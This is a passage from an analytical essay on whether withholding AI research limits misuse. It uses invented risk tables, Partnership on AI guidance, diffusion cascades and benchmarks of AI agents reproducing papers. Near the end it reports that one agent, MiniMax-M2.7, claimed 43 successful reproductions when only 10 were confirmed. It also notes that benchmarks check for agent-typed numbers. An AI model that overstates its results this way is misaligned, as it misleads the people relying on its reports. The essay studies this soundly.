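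Suppose one paper describes a simple trick that makes any freely downloadable model much better at impersonating people in writing. This result is idea-limited. Another paper gives a recipe for training a large model from scratch to do the same thing, and this result is execution-limited. The figures in the table are invented.

| Paper | Actor | w | a | k | Added risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
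| Trick | Lone amateur | 5% | 60% | 2% | 2.9 |
| Trick | Funded criminal group | 50% | 90% | 10% | 40.5 |
| Trick | State laboratory | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.7 |
| Recipe | Lone amateur | 5% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.0045 |
| Recipe | Funded criminal group | 50% | 5% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Recipe | State laboratory | 10% | 75% | 80% | 1.5 |

Adding up the rows for each paper gives the expected number of extra actors that do harm. It is 0.46 for the trick and 0.03 for the recipe, so the trick is about 15 times as hazardous. The criminal group is in the Goldilocks zone for the trick. The state laboratory could use the trick just as well but would probably have found it anyway.

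There may be a thousand amateurs, in which case the trick would produce about 29 extra misusers among them alone, and the recipe about 0.05. If the weights were released along with the recipe, an amateur's chance of success might rise to 60 percent, and the thousand amateurs would add 27 misusers.

The example assumes that every misuse is equally harmful, though a state could probably do far more damage than an amateur. It also assumes that knowledge from another source would be as useful as the paper. More seriously, nobody has measured a or k for criminals. If the criminal group's chance of carrying out the recipe were 50 percent instead of 5, its added risk would be 15 points instead of 1.5. Authors can use the formula to find which guess matters most, but they still have to make that guess themselves.

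### Does easy replication make withholding pointless?

Critics of OpenAI argued in 2019 that withholding GPT-2 was futile. Gokaslan and colleagues wrote that delaying its release relied on the model being hard to copy, and that two master's students new to language modelling had copied it. They inferred that "an overwhelming number of interested parties" could do the same.

That inference goes too far. The students had donated computing and Grover's tested code, and Connor Leahy's attempt, described in *Addendum*, produced a much weaker model. The students showed that *a* was high for able people with a sponsor and good code, but many spammers presumably have neither.

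Shevlane and Dafoe also object to judging a policy by its effect on the most capable attacker. A state may well be able to reproduce the research, but they argue that authors should consider all wrongdoers, many of whom have little access to talent or computing. In the invented example, withholding the trick would greatly hinder the thousand amateurs, though it would hardly affect the state laboratory.

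Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students, also told Shevlane and Dafoe that computer security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI's delay lasted several. A month suits a flaw that a vendor can patch, but society needs much longer to adjust to cheap fake text, if it can adjust at all. *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, a guide from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and charities, accepts that withholding research will often not prevent misuse permanently. The coalition argues that withholding still reduces the number of capable attackers and buys time to prepare.

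Time is only worth buying if defenders use it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, modelled a developer that gives a model's weights to selected defenders before releasing them to everyone. The chance that these defenders have protection in place before attackers find a substitute, and before the public release, is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where τ is the length of the head start in years, μ is the defenders' rate of deployment and λ is the attackers' rate of finding a substitute. The average waiting times are 1/μ and 1/λ. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11 percent of the time, and even an unlimited one would hardly do better. If defenders need about five months and attackers about a year, the figure is 70 percent. These numbers are illustrations too, but they show why the length of a delay says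 little about its value.

### How later work fills the gaps

Some authors may feel safe because readers lack the know-how to use their papers. Earlier cases support the idea that this lack of know-how offers protection for a while. In the invented example, the criminal group has only a 5 percent chance of carrying out the recipe because it lacks the know-how.

Cottier describes a process he calls a diffusion cascade. At first, only one developer can make a particular model. Other developers then publish tools, data and smaller advances, each of which gives outsiders something they lacked. More and more people can therefore act on the original paper, even though it hasn't changed.

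GPT-3 went through such a cascade. Nvidia published the kind of training software that OpenAI had withheld, and Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all built on it. Gokaslan told Shevlane that with this code and enough money, a high school student could train a model like GPT-2. That is probably an exaggeration, since experienced teams struggled with larger models. Until OPT-175B came out in May 2022, developers mostly obtained models like GPT-3 through their own incremental research. Afterwards, outsiders could get a replica from a team that had shared one.

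A cascade raises k as well as a, because attackers also become more likely to find an equivalent recipe elsewhere. Suppose that later tools raise the criminal group's chance of success from 5 to 60 percent, and its chance of getting the recipe anyway from 40 to 70 percent. The added risk is then

0.5 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.09

or 9 points, six times the original estimate. If k eventually reached 100 percent, the paper would add nothing. Missing know-how therefore protects best in the early years, and a paper that few people can use when it appears may do most of its harm somewhat later. Cascades probably do much less where the missing part is physical, as with making a toxic molecule.

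For similar reasons, Shevlane and Dafoe advise authors to judge the line of research a paper belongs to, including the models likely to follow. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, some critics said it would be useless for propaganda because nobody could steer what it wrote. Grover and another model, CTRL, soon let users specify things such as an article's title.

A developer that wanted to slow a cascade would have to withhold much more than the model, including, according to Cottier, the training software, the datasets and the details of how it split the work among its chips. He thinks a developer acting alone would do best to conceal that the model exists. Partnership on AI describes a hypothetical case in which an organisation misjudges which parts of its research are safe to publish, and a student rebuilds the system from those parts. The cascade makes this case plausible.

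### What if another group will publish anyway?

Suppose five laboratories have the same dangerous result, and each expects one of the others to publish it. Each can truthfully say that its own paper will make hardly any difference, so all five publish. Shevlane and Dafoe want authors to set this consideration aside and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Partnership on AI asks authors how likely it is that another group will make the same discovery, and how soon. Both questions help estimate the effect of publishing a single paper. If a rival's version is due next week, withholding the paper delays attackers by about a week. Shevlane and Dafoe's question is better for a conference, or for a group of laboratories that can agree on a rule, because a rule also changes what rivals do. An author who follows such a rule alone may lose credit for the discovery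 and achieve little beyond setting an example.

Partnership on AI suggests some ways to reduce that drawback. Authors could hold a paper back until another group is close to publishing similar work, though they would need to know what the other group was doing. They could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the paper's text. The hash reveals nothing about the contents but lets the authors prove later that they had written the paper by the date they published the hash.

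### What withholding costs

Withholding also keeps knowledge from defenders. The Grover team argued that a model that writes fake news is useful for detecting it, and Gokaslan and colleagues gave the same reason for releasing their copy of GPT-2. The argument has some force, but the Grover team also found that fakes were harder to catch if they had already been filtered through its detector, so a forger with the detector could use it to discard the fakes most likely to be caught. Companies such as Facebook would have to do much of the detecting. They employ many AI researchers and are among the defenders most likely to make such discoveries themselves.

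Smaller defenders may have no such alternative. In Commey's model, the chance that a group still lacks a substitute after t years is e^(−λt), so a release adds most for the group that would otherwise wait longest. At his baseline rates, the chance after one year is 39 percent for sophisticated attackers and 50 percent for defenders, so release helps defenders more if both groups find the released model equally useful. With different rates, the chances are 82 percent for attackers and 22 percent for defenders, and release mostly helps attackers. Opportunistic attackers with no other source gain almost the full benefit in either case.

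Commey's results depend heavily on what the analyst considers plausible. Tight control of the weights was the best policy for 8 percent of the combinations he tested within narrow ranges, and for 32 percent within wide ones. His model also concerns weights, which a small security team could download and use, whereas that team could do little with a paper on training a large model. The argument from defence is therefore weaker for execution-limited papers.

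The harm that withholding papers does to oversight is harder to avoid. Outsiders learn from publications what laboratories are working on, and Shevlane and Dafoe consider some of this transparency necessary for holding laboratories to account. Partnership on AI adds that a company could cite safety when it wants to protect its intellectual property. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a company has done this, because they would need to read the withheld paper.

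One way to limit this drawback is to separate the evidence for a claim from the means of reproducing the result. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure, from full public release of code and data to more restricted forms. This might work well for a safety test, whose results outsiders can check under supervision. It helps less when the idea itself is dangerous, because readers learn the idea from the claim.

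### What reviewers now ask

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects papers without review if their authors omit a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society. Under its code of ethics, authors should add safeguards when they release models with a high risk of misuse, for example by making users agree to a code of conduct. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for language processing conferences, expects authors to discuss possible positive or negative effects on society.

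These requirements have limited force. NeurIPS (2026) describes its ethics review as a second round, mainly for papers that the ordinary reviewers have flagged. Acceptance depends only on the ordinary reviews. The checklist's questions on reproducibility may even raise the hazard of some papers, because they encourage authors to supply details that an attacker would otherwise lack.

Researchers address misuse unevenly, even in fields where it is an obvious concern. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Of these, 57 percent acknowledged that others could misuse the work, but only 15 percent reported countermeasures. In 43 percent, the authors did not release their code, though they didn't give security as the reason. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) suggests that, before developers publish a new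 security model, review boards should assess how it might spread.

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recommends a similar separation. Ordinary reviewers would check whether authors had thought seriously about the consequences, and a panel from several disciplines would decide what to do about risky papers. The panel should not rely on the authors' own list of risks, because that would give authors a reason to leave out the worst ones. A panel may still have little influence. An American biosecurity board once recommended removing parts of some research but reversed itself after seeing a revised manuscript, so nobody knows whether the authors would have complied.

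Laboratories publish little about how they review their own papers. Partnership on AI noted in 2021 that some companies had internal review procedures but rarely made the details public. Google DeepMind reportedly adopted stricter rules in 2025 that delay papers with strategic value to the company, but a paper's strategic value doesn't show how dangerous it is to others.

None of these schemes appears to assess missing know-how directly, though Partnership on AI's comes closest. In its guide, the organization asks authors to consider who might misuse the research and whether those people have the computing power, money, technical ability, expertise and data to do so. It also advises authors to report how much computing they used, partly because this indicates what an imitator would need, and it treats code that runs on hundreds of chips as riskier than code that runs on one. But an author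 could follow all of this guidance without considering which settings the paper omits or how many attempts failed before one worked.

A laboratory could measure some of this before publication by giving the draft to capable people who had no part in the work and asking them to reproduce the result. It would record how long they took and what they had to ask the authors. Livermore ran a similar test when it gave three young physicists a library and told them to design a bomb. Such a test would be a better guide to what a rival laboratory could do than to what a fraudster could do. For a model like GPT-3, it would also cost millions of dollars in computing.

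## Can AI agents supply the know-how that a paper omits?

Having outsiders reproduce a draft would be much cheaper if AI agents could do the work instead. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again for hours. If an agent can reproduce a paper, anyone who can rent that agent may not need an experienced team to do so. Researchers have tested agents on reproducing papers since at least 2024, and the results depend heavily on what the agents are given besides the paper.

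### Rebuilding experiments from the text

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a test developed at OpenAI, required agents to rebuild the experiments in 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference without looking at the papers' original code. The team then ran each agent's program on a clean machine to separate real results from numbers the agent had typed in.

For each paper, one of its authors helped to write a marking scheme in the form of a tree. The paper as a whole is at the top, its main findings branch off below, and at the ends are small requirements that a judge can pass or fail, 8,316 of them across the 20 papers. Some concern whether the code looks right, others whether it ran or whether the results match. The score at each branching point is a weighted average of the scores below it. Suppose a paper has two findings with weights of 3 and 1, and an agent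 meets half the requirements for the first and none for the second. It scores

(3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / (3 + 1) = 0.375

or 37.5 percent. An agent can therefore score 20 percent without fully reproducing any paper.

The best agent in the main test, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 percent. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2 percent, and 24.4 percent in a version that didn't let it stop early. Eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning also took part. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work, against 26.6 percent for o1. The model led at first because it wrote a lot of code in the first hour, but it barely improved after that, and the people overtook it after about a day.

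The people and the agents also received notes in which the papers' authors clarified vague points in the papers. PaperBench therefore supplies some of the missing know-how, and all the scores would probably have been lower without the notes.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) runs PaperBench on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and prompts them to keep going because agents still tend to stop early. Scores from the two studies aren't directly comparable, since the newer one uses GPT-4o-mini as its judge. In OpenAI's trial of judges, GPT-4o-mini matched human graders much less well than the judge Starace and colleagues chose (0.59 against 0.83, where 1 is perfect).

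### A race to train GPT-2

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, used a task closer to the daily work of a large laboratory. Since June 2024, volunteers have competed to train the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. In less than a year they cut the time from 45 minutes to under three, publishing the program behind each record. Zhao and colleagues gave agents the program for one record and asked them to match the next, for 19 pairs of records. They measured the share of the speed-up that the agent recovered:

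share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If one record took ten minutes and the next took eight, an agent that reaches nine minutes has recovered half of the speedup. Some agents also received hints about what the volunteers had changed. The table gives the average results for OpenAI's o3-mini, which was generally the best of the four models when given hints. The ranges cover five ways of organising its attempts.

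| Hint | Share of the speed-up recovered |
|---|---|
| None | Under 20 percent |
| Short description in words | 16 to 26 percent |
| Miniature paper | 12 to 25 percent |
| Pseudocode (an outline of the program) | 40 to 43 percent |
| All three | 24 to 46 percent |

Agents given a miniature paper did little or no better than agents given no hint, while pseudocode roughly doubled the gain. This makes sense if prose leaves out choices that a programmer has to make. The agents also had trouble building on their own work. Starting from the first record, o3-mini recovered about 60 percent of the next speed-up, about 20 percent of the one after that, and none of the third.

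Agents have since become much better at the race itself. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2026 experiment by Prime Intellect in which agents reportedly beat the human baseline. But those agents searched many training configurations for the fastest one, so the result doesn't show that they can follow a written description any better.

### What newer tests found

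Rerunning a paper's analysis is now nearly a solved problem for AI models when the code and data are available. In 2024, models could reproduce about 20 percent of the results in a test called CORE-Bench, and 15 months later they had nearly mastered it. But the test included only papers whose code was known to work.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) sorted 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers by what their authors had released. For each paper, it chose one result in advance, usually from the experiment needing the least compute to support the main claim, and gave an agent a fixed number of chip-hours to reproduce it. Another model then checked the logs of each run instead of relying on the agent's report.

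The strongest of the four agents, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 14 of 34 papers (41 percent) that came with code, data and weights. It reproduced 9 of 33 when it had to train the model itself, and 4 of 33 when there was no code. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did best without code, reproducing 5 of 33. Raff reproduced 63.5 percent of the papers he attempted from their text. He worked on different papers, under different rules and without a deadline, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that these agents are worse at the task than a patient expert. The team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and the best of them might well have done better.

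Failed attempts used an average of 29 percent of their computing budget, so the agents did not run out of computing power. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was to write the method from scratch and never check any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Successful agents usually ran the authors' own program. When they had to rebuild something, they tested it against a published number before using much computing power on it. In another 76 runs, the agent ran the right experiment but did not reproduce the published result. Since nobody repeated those experiments by hand, the cause could be the agent, chance or the paper.

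Training can improve an agent's ability to fill such gaps. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, removed graphs of results from 100 well-known papers and asked agents to recreate each graph within an hour, on a seventh of one GPU. They trained Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that uses GPT-5.5 to write code, on 242 of these tasks. On 68 unseen tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences, Faraday scored on average 6 percent higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8 percent higher than GPT-5.5 alone. A GPT-5.5 agent graded the results, which is a weakness, but in cases where it preferred Faraday's work, human experts did too.

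Outside machine learning, the results are worse. On the physics papers in *PRBench* (2026), the best agent scored 34 percent overall. It understood the methods well, but no agent completed any task from reading the paper to producing the correct numbers.

### The laboratories' own figures

Anthropic and OpenAI report larger gains, though both are measuring their own products. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude must speed up code that trains a small model, with the new code still passing the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, and that real training runs would not speed up by this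 much. The improvement between models is still impressive, but an agent that can time every attempt has a much easier job than one that has to guess what a paper left out.

Another example from Anthropic is closer to the work recorded in OPT's logbook. After a routine upgrade, tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster, and Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible. That took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Anthropic chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often Claude succeeds.

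In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company's researchers therefore still supplied some of the know-how.

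Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Agents seem to be answering questions that people once had to ask a colleague. But OpenAI's agents work with the company's own code and systems, and its engineers can correct them, advantages that an outsider using the same model lacks.

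### Good engineers, poor researchers

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do original research by giving Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. The agent had six days per question, $3,000 for its own running costs and additional money for GPUs. The original authors then reviewed its work as if it had been submitted to the conference.

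Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agent had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing because a system folder was missing. Before the test, 9 of 11 colleagues had expected it to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix.

The agent's judgement was much worse. The researchers thought its first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but it dropped them after small, weak experiments. On one question it had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised its drafts, it added caveats instead of starting again. It finished both projects with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

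Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of human control. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways.

This test was harder than reproducing a paper because the agent had to decide which idea to pursue, which experiment would settle the question and when to give up. Readers of a published paper can follow the decisions its researchers already made. A paper therefore gives an agent much of the judgement it lacks, and the agent can do much of the engineering that the paper leaves out, so the two are likely to be more useful together than alone.

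### What an agent can learn, and where

The table sorts missing know-how by what an agent would need to acquire it.

| Know-how | Example | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Public but scattered | BigScience's rule for starting weights | Access to the web |
| Unstated but cheap to test | The small details of PPO | A few chips and a published result to aim for |
| Visible only in large runs | An optimiser that diverges after a trillion tokens | A large cluster |
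| Withheld | How a leading laboratory scores its models' attempts in post-training | Internal documents or staff |

Agents have the clearest advantage when the missing know-how is public but scattered. An agent that had read the OLMo 2 report could have suggested QK-norm to the Marin engineers before their run began. But an agent may not make good use of what it reads. When Zhao and colleagues gave two models the documentation for an unfamiliar software component, both did slightly worse.

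Trial and error is cheap for small experiments. Runs in Salunkhe and colleagues' test cost $12.21 on average, or $66 per confirmed success. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), a study of how to recover tacit knowledge automatically, allows five attempts per paper, of up to two hours each. The published result is useful even when the method is vague, because the agent can check its guesses against it.

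This approach doesn't extend to the largest training runs. Salunkhe and colleagues capped each experiment at 96 chip-hours. OPT-175B used

992 chips × 24 hours × 56 days ≈ 1.3 million chip-hours

or about 14,000 times as many, on slower chips. Some faults appear only at that scale. The optimiser Muon came out of the GPT-2 race and has since worked well on much larger models, but it diverged in one of Foreman's long runs. An agent could repeat the race a thousand times without learning that this might happen.

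### Is Collins right about machines?

Collins expected machines to go on lacking collective tacit knowledge, because people acquire it by living in a society. Language was one of his main examples, but language models now challenge his view because they learned to write fluently from text. The models may only have acquired a society's knowledge second-hand, from text that records how it lives, as a defender of Collins could argue. This makes little practical difference if the knowledge is good enough for the job.

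The rejected papers fit his view better. Researchers share a sense of what makes a study worth publishing, and it changes over time without anyone writing all of it down. Claude had the conference's review form and still misjudged the standard. But the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, so models have evidently picked up part of that standard. Since both papers were bad, we can't tell whether those reviewers would have recognised a good one.

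Anthropic's figures on research judgement are also mixed. Its staff collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. When the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

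Even if Collins is right, missing know-how offers little protection against someone who wants to reproduce a paper. The laser builders and the Glasgow physicists mostly lacked relational knowledge, which a machine can use once somebody states it or an experiment reveals it. Faraday also learned to fill gaps in papers from graded practice, without written rules, which is closer to how an apprentice learns.

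Agents may also change how know-how passes between people. One Anthropic employee described work before Claude as a "gift economy of small favors", in which colleagues helped each other get a script running. The employee said Claude is faster, but each request to it is a lost chance to work with another person. If engineers stop asking each other for help, they may learn less from each other, and more of the know-how may end up in records of what agents did. A company can keep these records when staff leave, but a thief can copy them.

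### How much time agents save with the paper in hand

In the formula for the time a paper saves, Eₚ is the time an actor needs to carry out a result with the paper. For a strong actor, the computation itself limits how far agents can reduce it. Meta's team took about 78 days to copy GPT-3, and its chips would have needed about 33 days even without a single interruption. If agents had halved the remaining 45 days, the project would have taken

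33 + 45 / 2 ≈ 56 days

Perfect agents could have saved all 45 and made the project 2.4 times as fast. To go faster still, Meta would have needed more chips or a more efficient way to train.

A start-up or criminal group with money but little experience may gain more. By Cottier's formula and recent chip prices, an experienced team could train GPT-3 for about $750,000, while a less experienced one would need about $2.3 million. An agent as good as an experienced engineer could remove most of that difference. No public test has shown that agents can do this on a large cluster without experts, so that saving is an upper limit for now.

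For someone with a laptop and a few hundred dollars, an agent hardly changes Eₚ for a frontier model, because it doesn't provide the computing cluster needed to train one. For a small experiment, Eₚ can fall from never to a few days if the person couldn't program. This applies to work done entirely on a computer, since the trial with biology novices found no clear benefit from AI help in laboratory work.

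A novice also has trouble telling whether the agent has succeeded. One of the agents that Salunkhe and colleagues tested, MiniMax-M2.7, reported 43 successful reproductions, but the checks confirmed only 10. An expert might notice the false reports, but a novice probably wouldn't unless success was obvious, as it is in some kinds of misuse. A fraudster, for example, can easily hear whether a fake voice is convincing.

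Developers can also withhold this kind of help. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited what its Fable 5 model can do in frontier AI research. Such limits affect people who rent the model from its developer, but they don't stop anyone from downloading DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which reproduced more papers than any other agent in Salunkhe and colleagues' test.
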